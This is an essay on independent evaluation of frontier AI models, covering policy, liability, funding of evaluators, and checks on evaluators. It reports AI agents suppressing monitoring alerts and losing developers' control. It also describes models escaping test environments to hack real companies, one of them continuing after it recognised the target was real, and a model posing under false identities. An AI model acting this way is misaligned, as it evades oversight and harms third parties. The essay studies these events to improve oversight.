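Under the accord's text, as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), an outside auditor assesses whether a company's controls "are operating as intended". This is a weaker check than it first appears, because the company decides what its controls are intended to do. If it designs a filter that blocks only the crudest requests for help with a weapon, an auditor could truthfully report that the filter works. The four commitments also include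 no promise to publish what the auditor finds.

The Accord has had some effect. OpenAI tied its November agreements to it, although Sam Altman had promised outside access before the signing. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices. Those meetings could produce a shared protocol, but the companies being evaluated would write it.

### What the law requires

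| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Whom it covers | Outside evaluation or audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025 | Large developers that offer models in the EU | Recommended |
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary | Companies that sign it | Expected, with exceptions |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Frontier developers | Not required |
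| Illinois SB 315 | Law, with audits from 2028 | Frontier developers | Annual independent audit |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill before Congress | Frontier developers, with duties that depend on size | Independent audit |

The EU comes closest to a common rule for pre-release tests. NPR reports that the AI Act recommends that large developers use outside evaluators but doesn't require it. The Code goes further by committing signatories to use outside evaluators for models that pose systemic risk, unless the model is at least as safe as a comparable earlier one, or they search early and can't find anyone qualified. Both exceptions are reasonable, but a company could stretch either, since it makes the first judgement about how safe its model is and how hard it has searched.

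New York's law requires safety disclosures and incident reports, and creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services. California's SB 53 has similar duties. Illinois was the first state to require annual independent audits, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026). This is consistent with NPR's finding that no law required outside evaluation of a model. The Illinois audits have yet to begin, and they will check whether a company complies with the state's safeguards, which may not involve testing a model.

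The FRONTIER Act would apply nationwide. Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced it on 23 July with cosponsors from both parties. Licensed private bodies, called independent verification organisations, would judge whether a company's safety framework keeps catastrophic risks within acceptable bounds. This test is more demanding than the Accord's, because a framework can operate as intended and still fail to contain the risk.

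As introduced, the bill could also remove an audit duty before that duty takes effect. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the bill would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in areas that include third-party audits. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that the office of Lori Trahan, the bill's leading Democratic cosponsor, said it would federalise the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. On 19 November, Trahan outlined a revision that would keep stronger state laws and let federal officials order developers to correct inadequate safeguards. She had not yet published the text of a new bill.

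Any bill that Congress has not passed by 3 January lapses when the new Congress convenes. Democrats will then control both chambers, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. Trump dislikes measures that might slow the industry, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 and 67 votes if everyone votes. A federal audit law therefore needs either his signature or many Republican votes. The FRONTIER Act already has some Republican support, but Republicans may like it less once it no longer overrides state law.

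The details of any new law will matter as much as whether it passes. Representative Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act, for example, would let the Homeland Security Department order a shutdown after serious incidents, but it covers only systems offered to third parties and excludes incidents during structured testing. The Hugging Face attack involved an unreleased model and began inside a test. An audit law with the same limits would miss the internal use that embedded evaluators are there to study.

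### California's suit against OpenAI

California is already using general laws that don't mention AI against an AI company. On 16 November its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco over the Hugging Face attack. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and that its testing is a public nuisance, meaning a danger to the community. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. No court has ruled on these allegations. OpenAI says the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI company has identified.

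California wants court orders and any profits from the alleged misconduct. It also wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). If the court counted 80 incidents as one violation each by the two named defendants, the penalties would total $400,000. A court could count violations differently and reach a far larger sum, but the orders are still likely to matter more. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reports that the orders would force OpenAI to introduce monitoring systems and secure testing environments.

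Neither of those is an outside evaluation, so the suit would encourage a shared protocol only indirectly. A company that fears being sued may want an independent report to show that it took reasonable care. The hospital could use the same report in its defence. Both would benefit more from a recognised protocol than from tests the developer designed, because a court could use the protocol as a standard for judging them.

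Lawsuits can also make companies more secretive. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that Bonta cites OpenAI's own disclosure that internal agents had suppressed monitoring alerts, along with a research report OpenAI published on how hard capable models are to supervise. Other companies may conclude that publishing such things is unwise. In the five-company example, the suit makes disclosure riskier, but it also makes silence riskier because it accuses OpenAI of obstructing the state's investigation.

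The state alleges that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. OpenAI had given about 1,300 transcripts of its agents' work to the investigators it invited. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the state. If the allegation is accurate, the invited researchers learned more than the prosecutor did, despite having no legal powers, probably because OpenAI had less to fear from them. A law that compels evaluation would need to specify in detail what access companies must give, or they may hand over as little as they can.

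### What buyers could demand

A large customer could act without waiting for Congress by refusing to buy any model that lacks a recent report under a named protocol. In the five-company example, a company that didn't publish would then earn nothing from this customer. Even if disclosure costs 1, company 2 would still come out 1 ahead by publishing, so it has a reason to do it. Company 1 would break even at best. The buyer gets nearly the same result as when disclosure was free.

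The hospital's contract could ask for four things:

- results for the exact version and settings it will use
- notice before the provider changes them
- the evaluator's statement of any redactions and limits on access
- the right to stop paying if the report lapses and nobody renews it

A single hospital has little chance of getting these terms from OpenAI, but a national health service might get them. Brundage and colleagues recommend that governments put audit requirements into their purchasing rules, with the strictest ones in areas such as health and defence.

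Purchasing rules would affect only companies that want the contract, and only the products they sell. A developer could have the model it sells to hospitals evaluated thoroughly while running an unreleased model with no outside scrutiny. To prevent this, the buyer would have to ask for an audit of the whole company.

### What insurers could demand

Insurers have a financial interest in telling careful developers from careless ones. Suppose an insurer covers a developer against a single loss of $50 million. A careful developer has a 0.5% chance of such a loss each year, and a careless one a 2.5% chance, so their expected annual claims are $250,000 and $1.25 million. If the insurer can't tell them apart and half its customers are careless, it must charge everyone $750,000 before costs and profit. A careful developer that could prove it was careful would save up to $500,000 a year, which would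 pay for a good deal of testing. The insurer would also want every applicant to take the same tests.

Insurers are hesitant to cover AI risks. Freedman and Hadfield say that insurers lack a trusted outside basis for assessing the catastrophic ones. Some insurers have asked governments to let them exclude AI risks from their policies. Brundage and colleagues want governments to settle those requests quickly. They also recommend that public buyers require frontier developers to hold explicit cover for AI risks. Developers would then seek insurance, which would give insurers a reason to ask for evaluations.

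Insurance suits frequent, moderate losses better than catastrophes. An insurer can estimate how often a chatbot gives a customer the wrong refund, but it has almost no data on how likely an agent is to shut down a power grid. It also can't easily spread the risk if thousands of its customers use the same model, since one fault could lead all of them to claim at once. For the worst harms, a legal duty will probably be more useful than an insurer's demands.

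### How far developers have gone

Developers have so far agreed to be evaluated, but they haven't agreed on how the evaluations should be done. NPR reports that several evaluation organisations have adopted AEF-1, a standard that calls for evaluators to have 20 business days or more in many cases. But an evaluator can't make a developer meet the standard, as SecureBio's four days with Astra showed.

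Anthropic and OpenAI have gone furthest with third-party evaluation, with evaluators inside both companies. They still negotiate separate terms with each evaluator, so even their arrangements are hard to compare.

Google took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report* and let outsiders run a double-blind test on a small commercial model. Both show that it will accept unfamiliar kinds of scrutiny, but neither committed it to a particular test before its next major release.

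Meta also took part in METR's report and signed the Accord, but it refused to sign the EU Code in July 2025. Mark Zuckerberg welcomed the Accord's "multiple layers of audits and reviews", so he evidently does not object to outside checks as such.

**xAI** signed the Accord, and in 2025 it signed the safety and security chapter of the EU Code. METR's report did not name xAI, but companies could leave that exercise without public notice, so its absence is weak evidence about its willingness to take part.

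**Chinese developers** are outside the Accord, which only American companies signed. METR tested DeepSeek and Qwen models without the developers' involvement, so it could examine what the released models can do, but not how the companies trained them or used them internally.

Evaluators could test these Chinese models because their developers had released the weights. This matters for the disclosure argument because an open-weight developer can't keep its model's abilities secret when anyone with suitable computers can measure and publish them. A shared protocol could therefore spread quickly among open models without the developers' agreement. Evaluators could run the core tests on every important release and compare the results with those of closed models.

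If a test finds a problem after release, OpenAI can fix or withdraw a model that runs on its own servers. A developer that has published weights can't recall the copies other people have downloaded, and some of those people may train away the safeguards. Testing before release therefore matters more for open models, even though they are easier to test afterwards. The protocol should include trying to remove the safeguards through further training, as OpenAI did before it released gpt-oss.

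### Objections to a common requirement

Companies object that evaluation delays releases. Twenty business days is four weeks, and a rival could launch first. According to Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies AI capabilities, outside evaluators often get just 10 to 14 days' notice before a release. However, a company loses ground only if its rivals don't have to wait too, so the objection is an argument for applying the same requirement to all of them. Evaluators could also shorten the delay by starting on earlier checkpoints and using the last weeks to see what has changed. The remaining delay would hurt customers who need the new model, and it is easier to justify for a large jump in capability than for a minor update.

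On trade secrets, Brundage and colleagues reply that companies already share sensitive information with financial auditors, potential buyers of the business and security testers. They suggest that only part of the audit team should see especially sensitive material, on the company's premises and under a strict non-disclosure agreement. The company's board could read the full report, and the public could read a redacted version. This answers most of the objection, but not the worry about evaluators who work with several rivals.

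Competition law is a less familiar problem. The Accord's signatories have agreed to meet and set standards, and Crowell & Moring warn that this may raise antitrust concerns. Plaintiffs have already sued over the companies' alleged coordination to "pace" AI development. An agreement on how to count cheating in a test seems unlikely to harm customers. It would do more for safety if the companies agreed not to release any model until it passed, but that looks much more like rivals restricting supply. They could reduce the risk by leaving the protocol to an independent body that includes evaluators and buyers. If Congress required the test, they would not need to agree among themselves.

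Small firms worry about cost, since a test that OpenAI could easily afford could use up a start-up's budget. Legislators have mostly responded by exempting small firms or requiring less of them. SB 53 requires published safety frameworks only from developers with annual revenue above $500 million. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), the FRONTIER Act would vary its requirements by developer size.

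A developer's size is a convenient threshold but a poor guide to how dangerous its models are. A start-up with almost no revenue could release a model that is as good at hacking as a large company's. It would be better to run the short core test on models from every developer near the frontier, and to reserve the long evaluations for models that do well on the test's dangerous tasks, regardless of the developer's size.

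## Who chooses and pays the evaluator

A developer that agrees to a common test can still influence the result by choosing who runs it. Under the White House Accord, each company picks its own auditor, and the Accord's four commitments don't stop it from switching auditors the next year. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* reports that experts worry about evaluators' independence for this reason. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC (2026) that an auditor who publishes an unfavourable report has to wonder whether they will lose business.

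### What an honest report can cost

Suppose an evaluator has found a serious problem in a developer's model. It can report the problem plainly or soften the report, perhaps by calling the finding preliminary and moving it to an appendix. The evaluator expects future fees from this developer to be worth $4 million. A plain report raises the chance of losing them by 50 percentage points, so reporting plainly costs the evaluator $2 million in expected fees.

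A softened report has a 10% chance of exposure, for instance because the model later causes harm and someone compares the report with the test records. If exposure would cost the evaluator $20 million, softening would cost it $2 million on average, which equals what it gains by softening. The evaluator therefore comes out ahead on average whenever exposure would cost less than $20 million.

An evaluator can't lose more than it is worth, so larger fines may not deter a small one from softening its findings. If the organisation is worth $8 million, a $100 million fine deters it no more than an $8 million fine, because either would bankrupt it. Heavier penalties work only on evaluators rich enough to pay them, so most reforms have to change something other than the size of the penalty.

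| Reform | Term it changes | Softening pays unless exposure costs more than |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | $20 million |
| A lot decides who gets the next job | An adverse report adds 5 points to the chance of losing the fees, instead of 50 | $2 million |
| A fund guarantees most of the evaluator's income | The fees at stake fall from $4 million to $1 million | $5 million |
| Someone else repeats a sample of the tests | The chance of exposure rises from 10% to 40% | $5 million |
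| Heavier penalties for misleading reports | The cost of exposure rises | $20 million, but more evaluators would face a cost above it |

The middle three reforms together would lower the threshold to $125,000, which even a small evaluator could afford to lose. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why changing who pays isn't enough. If a central fund pays the $4 million but the developer still chooses the evaluator, the evaluator has just as much to lose from an honest report.

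A developer can also get a favourable report without any evaluator softening its findings. Suppose three honest evaluators each have an independent 30% chance of missing a dangerous behaviour. If a developer hires all three privately and publishes whichever report it prefers, it has about a 66% chance of getting at least one that misses the behaviour (1 − 0.7³). Brundage and colleagues want standard terms of engagement that prevent this. Those terms would have to require companies to disclose each engagement when it begins, because otherwise a company could hide any unfavourable reports.

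Credit rating agencies, which grade how likely borrowers are to repay their debts, have a similar conflict because the borrowers usually pay them. *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compared two agencies' ratings of the same bonds in the 1970s. While Moody's charged borrowers and Standard & Poor's still charged investors, Moody's gave higher ratings. After Standard & Poor's began charging borrowers too, in 1974, the gap disappeared.

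### The Gujarat experiment

The strongest evidence that reform can work comes from a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013). The state required many industrial plants to have outside auditors measure their pollution and report it to the environmental regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, much as an AI company can under the Accord.

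The economists worked with the regulator and 473 plants. They randomly selected 233 of these for a new system and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system made four changes:

- The plant no longer chose its auditor. The economists assigned one at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a fixed fee, which was high enough to cover proper measurements.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges visited a random sample of plants soon after the auditor and repeated the measurements. These back-checks covered about a fifth of the auditors' readings.
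- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings agreed with the back-checks.

Under the old system, the audits were very unreliable. Auditors reported that only 7% of plants broke the legal limit for particulate matter (soot and dust), while the economists' own measurements showed that 59% did. A suspicious number of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit.

Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard, and the pollution readings they reported were 50% to 70% higher. The difference remained when the economists compared the same audit firms' work under both systems. This is the most useful finding for AI, because it means the improvement came from removing plants' ability to reward false reports, not from finding more honest auditors.

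Plants under the new system also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, a modest amount compared with how widely plants differed. The dirtiest plants made most of the reductions. They probably had the most to fear once the regulator received accurate readings, since it reserved its harshest penalties for extreme violations.

The experiment tested the changes as a package, so it can't show how much random assignment would have achieved without central payment, or how much either would have achieved without back-checks. In the model above, the reforms both lowered the cost of an honest report and raised the chance that a dishonest one would be exposed.

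### What carries over to AI

The finding about incentives should carry over to AI evaluation. AI evaluators are often idealistic people who could earn more elsewhere, and it would be unfair to assume they behave like the Gujarat auditors. But METR admits that its dependence on good relations with companies influenced some of its decisions, even though it takes no fees from them. Pressure on an evaluator's income could have a similar effect.

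Gujarat's method of checking measurements is harder to apply to AI. A back-checker there could put an instrument in the same chimney the auditor had measured and compare both readings with a legal limit. Two AI evaluators may both do competent work and still disagree about whether a model might deceive its developer. Paying AI evaluators for agreeing with a back-check could therefore encourage them to give the conventional answer. For now, such payments would suit only results that another evaluator can reproduce closely, such as a score on the short core test.

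Gujarat also had hundreds of plants, all of which had to admit an auditor. Only a handful of companies develop frontier models, and few evaluators can test them well. A company that dislikes its randomly assigned evaluator can usually refuse access, because no law requires it to admit one. Confidentiality is also a greater concern, because an evaluator may learn more trade secrets from testing a model than an auditor does from inspecting a factory's chimney.

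The experiment also depended on a regulator that could punish polluters. If nobody acts on an accurate report about a dangerous model, the developer has much less reason to make the model safer.

### How evaluators get their money now

METR relies on donations. In August 2026 it reported raising about $71 million in commitments over six months, which CNBC compares with total contributions of $13.6 million in 2024. The figures aren't directly comparable, because donors may pay a commitment over several years. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) announced about $17 million from a fund that pools money from many donors. That is more than METR's total contributions for 2024, so METR must have recorded part of it in other years.

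METR has not accepted funding from AI companies and bars donations from employees of frontier developers. It was previously open to donations from lab employees, according to its founder, Beth Barnes, as long as they weren't senior decision-makers and their gifts made up less than half of its funding. Its supporters include the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation and the UK's AI Security Institute, and it earns a small part of its income from a contract with the European AI Office.

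Critics still question METR's independence. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, has pointed to its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* describes a more specific allegation that some of METR's money comes from foundations connected to a large Anthropic shareholding. Protos had not checked the claim. METR's list of named supporters doesn't include those foundations, but the list is incomplete. METR could settle much of the argument by publishing each large donor's share of its income and any stake the donor holds in a company that METR evaluates.

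Apollo Research takes a different view of payment, arguing in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) that evaluators should be fairly compensated, as they are in larger, well-established industries. This is reasonable, because a field that relies on donors can grow only as fast as donors allow, and donors have interests of their own. But the ratings agencies are well established and still have a conflict of interest.

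Vals AI is a for-profit evaluator with outside investors. According to CNBC, it announced a $40 million funding round in August and has grown from eight employees to about 30 this year. Investment can make an evaluator less dependent on any one customer, since it can pay its staff for a while even if it loses an AI developer as a client. But investors eventually want a return, and an evaluator that needs to grow quickly will find it harder to turn away a large client.

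#### Anthropic and Accenture

Anthropic's arrangement with Accenture's Faculty is the clearest current case of a company choosing and paying its evaluator. AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that Anthropic will fund Accenture's work directly, and that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Anthropic said it was funding the work directly because the work is important and urgent, and that in the long term the money should come from "pooled or government sources".

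Faculty's parent company, Accenture, has other business with Anthropic that may be a bigger problem than the direct payment for evaluation. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that the two companies already run a joint business group, under a partnership they announced in December 2025. Accenture is large enough to survive losing an evaluation contract, but if the joint group earns money when businesses adopt Claude, a damaging report from Faculty could reduce Accenture's sales.

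The arrangement also fits poorly with Anthropic's own criteria. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic wants evaluators to hold no stake in the company and not to depend on it financially or operationally. A hospital should give one of Faculty's reports less weight than an equally thorough report from an evaluator with no such ties, although Faculty may do excellent technical work and Anthropic has been open about the funding.

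#### OpenAI and Goodfire

thezvi cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire, one of its four outside assessors, for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly turned the offer down because it thought it could be more valuable otherwise. That counts in its favour, but the size of the figure shows how a possible sale can dwarf ordinary fees. If an embarrassing report lowered the chance of a $5 billion sale by just one percentage point, it would cost the evaluator's owners $50 million on average, 25 times the cost of honesty in the example above.

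At OpenAI, Goodfire mainly helps researchers monitor and debug training, so its sale would do less damage than the sale of an organisation whose main job is to judge OpenAI. An evaluator that does both kinds of work should disclose takeover talks and should not publish a judgement of a company that is trying to buy it.

### The evaluators' open letter

The public letter that Geoffrey Hinton signed appeared on 18 September, the day Anthropic announced the Accenture partnership, with the names of more than 100 AI researchers on it. It called for embedded evaluators to be "meaningfully independent", and AFP quotes three minimum terms on commercial ties:

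- Frontier AI companies should not own or govern the evaluator.
- The evaluator should have no other significant commercial business with them.
- It should accept no payment or other reward that depends on what it finds.

The first term would rule out an evaluator that OpenAI had bought. Accenture appears to fail the second because of its joint business with Anthropic, unless the joint group is too small to count as significant. The third does not prohibit the company being evaluated from paying the evaluator, so Anthropic could fund Faculty directly and still comply.

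The third term is the hardest to enforce. No contract would promise higher fees for a favourable report, but a company can decline to rehire a strict evaluator. In the example, the $4 million in future fees therefore still depends on the findings. A company could address this by committing to several years of work in advance and giving up the right to end the contract over an unfavourable report. The evaluator would then have little to fear until renewal approached.

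### Dependence without payment

An evaluator that takes no fees can still need access to a company's models. METR does not accept compensation for its risk assessments, according to its *Featured Research*, but companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access to models and free tokens for using them. Barnes listed this free access among METR's ties to the labs.

Free tokens can be worth a lot. The investigation of the Hugging Face attack used about $400,000 of computing credits. An organisation with $71 million in commitments could buy that much if it had to, while a university group probably couldn't. Donors could remove this form of dependence fairly cheaply by paying for the tokens.

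Only the developer can provide access to an unreleased model. An evaluator that loses OpenAI's cooperation can't get the same model elsewhere, and its staff may have spent months learning how OpenAI's systems work. In the economic model, access takes the place of the $4 million. An evaluator that exists to study such models may value access more than any fee. Only a right of access that the developer can't withdraw would remove the pressure to please the developer.

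The companies have discussed a ban on working at two labs at once. This would increase the pressure on evaluators, because a team would have only one company to study and more to lose if that company ended the arrangement.

The prospect of a future job can also influence evaluators. AI companies hire people with the same skills and can usually pay them more than a non-profit can. A researcher who hopes to join Anthropic next year may hesitate to embarrass it this year, although a rigorous report might also impress a future employer. Brundage and colleagues propose cooling-off periods for people who move between AI companies and evaluators in either direction. These would have a real drawback in such a small field. METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff, and a long ban would keep former OpenAI employees, who know where to look, from evaluating OpenAI. A ban of about a year on assessing a former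 employer, with full disclosure afterwards, seems a fair compromise.

A company that pays for a test can gain an advantage on it. OpenAI, for example, funded FrontierMath and got access to many of its problems.

### Other ways to pay and choose

Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit. The main options solve different parts of the problem.

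| Method | What it improves | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Levy on developers | Companies must keep paying after a bad report | Needs a law, and companies will lobby over the rate |
| Voluntary pooled fund | Can start now, and no single company pays the evaluator | Contributors can leave |
| Government funding | Evaluators don't need developers' money | Budgets and priorities change |
| Payment by insurers | The payer loses money if a report is too kind | Insurers care mainly about the losses they cover |
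| Assignment by lot | Developers can't reward leniency with more work | Needs several qualified evaluators, and someone must still pay them |

A levy on AI companies would be the most dependable source of money. If the industry's annual revenue were $50 billion, a levy of 0.1% would raise $50 million a year. An independent body would have to distribute the money, since companies that controlled the spending could still favour lenient evaluators. A revenue-based levy would spare start-ups, including any that build dangerous models, but the common fund could still pay for their evaluations.

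A voluntary pool is easier to start, and METR's grant from the Audacious Project shows that donors will contribute to one. Companies could contribute as well, but a company that provides 60% of the money can threaten the whole fund by leaving. To reduce this risk, the fund could cap each company's share and require irrevocable five-year commitments.

Governments can fund evaluators without relying on developers. But they may also want their national AI companies to succeed, which gives them a different reason to prefer favorable results. According to CNBC, President Trump recently praised AI executives for their "tremendous self-policing" and signalled that he was unwilling to impede the industry's growth. An evaluator funded by several governments would be less exposed to this pressure than one that depended on a single administration.

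Insurers have the strongest financial reason to want an accurate evaluation, because they will charge too little if a report omits a danger. But an insurer may keep the report to itself, and it has little reason to pay for research into the catastrophic risks that insurers are reluctant to cover.

Choosing the evaluator by lottery changes who chooses but not who pays, so it can be combined with any of these sources of money. It works only if developers can't easily avoid the result. Suppose four evaluators qualify and one of them is lenient. A developer that chooses freely can always pick the lenient one, while a random draw gives it a 25% chance of getting that evaluator. If the developer can first reject two of the stricter evaluators on security grounds, its chance rises to 50%. Developers should therefore have to justify each objection to someone else.

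Drawing lots also suits some kinds of work better than others. If only SecureBio and one other organisation could run a biology test well, a draw between them would add little independence. A long embedded project needs staff who already understand the company's systems, so changing the team every few months would waste much of their time. It would be better to start with the short core test, because many organisations could learn to run it and a poor match would lose only a few days.

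Licensing would not make evaluators independent without rules on who chooses and pays them. Governor Gavin Newsom of California recently signed two bills, one creating a framework for independent verification organisations and the other a registry of AI auditors. Andrew Freedman, whose organisation Fathom promotes the licensing model, told CNBC that without government oversight evaluators could become dependent on large labs for revenue and "start rubber-stamping stuff". He is right about the danger, but a licensed evaluator that needs repeat business has the same reason to please its customer, and developers that can choose among licensed bodies can still look for the most lenient one.

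The best long-term arrangement would be a compulsory levy. A public body would choose evaluators by lot for the core test and award longer contracts for embedded work. Until a legislature creates the levy, companies could pay into a capped fund and let its trustees choose who runs the core test. Anthropic says it favours pooled funding, so it could make the first contribution.

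## Who checks the evaluators

An evaluator chosen at random and paid from a common fund has little reason to please the developer. It can still do the work badly or fail to protect the developer's secrets, and a hospital reading its report would have no way of knowing.

### Incompetence, bias and insecurity

An incompetent evaluator misses a dangerous ability because its tests are poor or it misreads the results. A biased evaluator sees the danger and plays it down. An evaluator with poor security exposes a developer's secrets or lets a model do harm outside the test. These failures need different remedies. For example, paying evaluators from a levy makes them less likely to be biased but doesn't improve their tests.

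Incompetent evaluation is hard to detect from outside because a weak test can produce a clean report even when the model is unsafe. According to NIST, CAISI has urged evaluators to search for cheating in their test runs and is changing its own procedures after finding examples. Sometimes nobody yet knows how to evaluate well. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that Ryan Greenblatt, who worked on the Hugging Face investigation, admitted afterward that he lacked good ways to understand what large groups of AI agents are doing and why.

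Security matters more when evaluators have deeper access to models. An evaluator that uses only a public chatbot poses little security risk, but one that tests unreleased models with their safeguards off could do serious damage by mistake, as happened several times in 2026.

### Tests that reached real organisations

Irregular, an Israeli start-up, tests how well unreleased models can hack. Its customers include Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. In a typical exercise, the model has to break into a fictional company on a simulated network. In some tests, the machines had internet access by mistake, and models attacked real organisations, treating them as part of the exercise.

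The table draws on Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Hindustan Times' *Meta's AI model ‘hacked’ another company's systems during testing*, and Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies*.

| Developer | What its models did | What is known of Irregular's part | When the public learned |
|---|---|---|---|
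| Anthropic | Three models got into the systems of three organisations, over six test runs | Its test environment had internet access that neither company knew about; in one scenario, the fictional target shared its name with a real website | 30 July |
| Meta | Muse Spark 1.1 got into one company's systems and reportedly altered them | Meta blames a configuration error by Irregular | Early August |
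| Google | A Gemini model got into three companies' systems | Its test environment allowed internet access; the fictional target shared its name with a real company | 18 September |

OpenAI (2026) also reported incidents at two outside testing partners, including Irregular. The attack on Hugging Face began in a test that OpenAI ran itself, so ITPro's *AI testing firm Irregular the source of ‘misconfigurations’* (2026) overstates Irregular's role by tracing all the incidents known by early August to the firm.

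Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* attributes the problem to a single test scenario, in which the made-up company name matched a real web address. This fits Google's account, but Anthropic describes three scenarios, only one of which involved such a match. All three had the unintended internet connection, which seems to be the more basic fault.

The fault went unnoticed until late July, when Anthropic reviewed 141,006 old test runs after the Hugging Face attack and found all three of its incidents, the earliest from April. It then told Irregular. Neither of the two victims it could reach at first had noticed the intrusion.

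Irregular says that such incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. The records of a hacking test are also full of suspicious activity, which makes a real attack hard to spot. These are fair reasons for missing the incidents, but finding an open internet connection didn't require reading the records. Anthropic accepts that carefully checking every route to the internet beforehand would have revealed the problem sooner. The security expert Matthew Mittelsteadt calls such checks "basic control measures" in Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026).

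Irregular disabled the test, reviewed its records and made sure the affected organisations were told. It is expanding its manual review of what models do, and plans to document each set-up with its customers and recheck fictional names before every run. According to Semafor's source, Irregular has also cut off internet access completely until it has a new way to contain models. This makes the tests safer but less realistic, since real attackers use the internet.

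Anthropic later found a fourth incident, in a test built by the same partner. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that outside partners must now meet requirements before running Anthropic's unreleased models without safeguards.

Public evaluators can have similar problems. According to Financial Express' *How Meta’s AI breached a real-world corporate network*, UK AISI found that Anthropic's Mythos 5 had contacted real software maintainers under false identities during a test with reduced safeguards.

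#### Who tells the public?

Irregular says it told the affected developers in late July, but the public didn't hear about Google's case until seven weeks later. Constantin (2026) argues in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* that people mistook one supplier's error for separate failures by several companies. That is largely right about the cause, but the models behaved differently. Anthropic's Opus 4.7 kept attacking after recognising that its target was real, whereas Google says Gemini stopped.

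Google thought the incidents did not warrant public disclosure because they caused no harm. Its model's restraint is reassuring, but the test environment still failed to contain the model, and Irregular's other customers needed to know that. Irregular waited for its customers to comment before publishing its own account. The companies paying Irregular therefore had a large say in when the public learned of its mistake.

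### METR's two security incidents

At the end of August, METR (2026) explained how the two attacks on its systems had happened. The key stolen in March came from a researcher's poorly protected application. Over three weeks, the thieves used credits worth about $600,000, which a developer had given METR for free. METR was slow to notice because its evaluations normally use many credits and the key had no spending limit.

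Hackers probed METR's systems in May, possibly to gain access to frontier models. METR had accidentally exposed a tool that could have revealed unpublished results, including some output from sensitive models. It took the tool offline when it learned of the attack, but restored it a few days later without noticing the flaw. An independent security researcher then found and reported the flaw. METR believes the attackers never reached the data.

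METR has since hired a head of security, separated its public systems from its internal ones and added spending alerts where it could. It also paid outside specialists to attack its systems and look for weaknesses.

METR had obtained a SOC 2 Type I certification before either incident, as it noted in February. For a Type I certification, an outside accountant assesses the design of an organisation's security controls at a single point in time. A Type II examination tests whether the controls work over a period of months, so it might have been more likely to catch a researcher who kept a key on the wrong machine. If an evaluator advertises a security certification, a hospital should ask which type it is.

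METR shared its account with several AI companies before publication and made minor wording changes. The account is still unusually frank, and it would be a mistake to trust METR less than an evaluator that has published nothing about its security.

### Repeating a sample of the work

The simplest check on competence is to have someone else repeat part of the work, as the back-checkers did in Gujarat. A second team could rerun some of an evaluator's tasks and reread some of its transcripts. If the evaluator has misjudged ten transcripts out of 200, a team that rereads 40 at random has about a 90% chance of seeing at least one of them. The evaluator must not know which 40 the team will choose, or it could take extra care over those.

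Repeating an evaluation is a good way to expose carelessness and invented results. It is less useful when the method itself is wrong, because a second team following the same instructions will probably get the same wrong answer.

Random sampling is a poor way to find rare events. Only six of the runs that Anthropic reviewed involved a break-in, so a random sample of 1,000 would have had about a 4% chance of including one. For security, a second team should inspect the test environment before anyone uses it.

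### Tests with planted faults

A proficiency test measures the evaluator instead of the model. Medical laboratories take these tests routinely. An organiser sends them samples with known contents and checks their results. For AI, the organiser could give evaluators a model trained to fail chemistry questions on purpose, a transcript in which the model cheats, or a marking program with a bug, and check whether they find the fault.

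Suppose an evaluator finds 14 of 20 planted faults. Its estimated detection rate is 70%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 48% to 85%, so it might miss half of such faults or only one in seven. With so few faults, a rival that found 17 might be no better. If an evaluator found 56 of 80, the estimate would still be 70%, but the interval would narrow to 59–79%.

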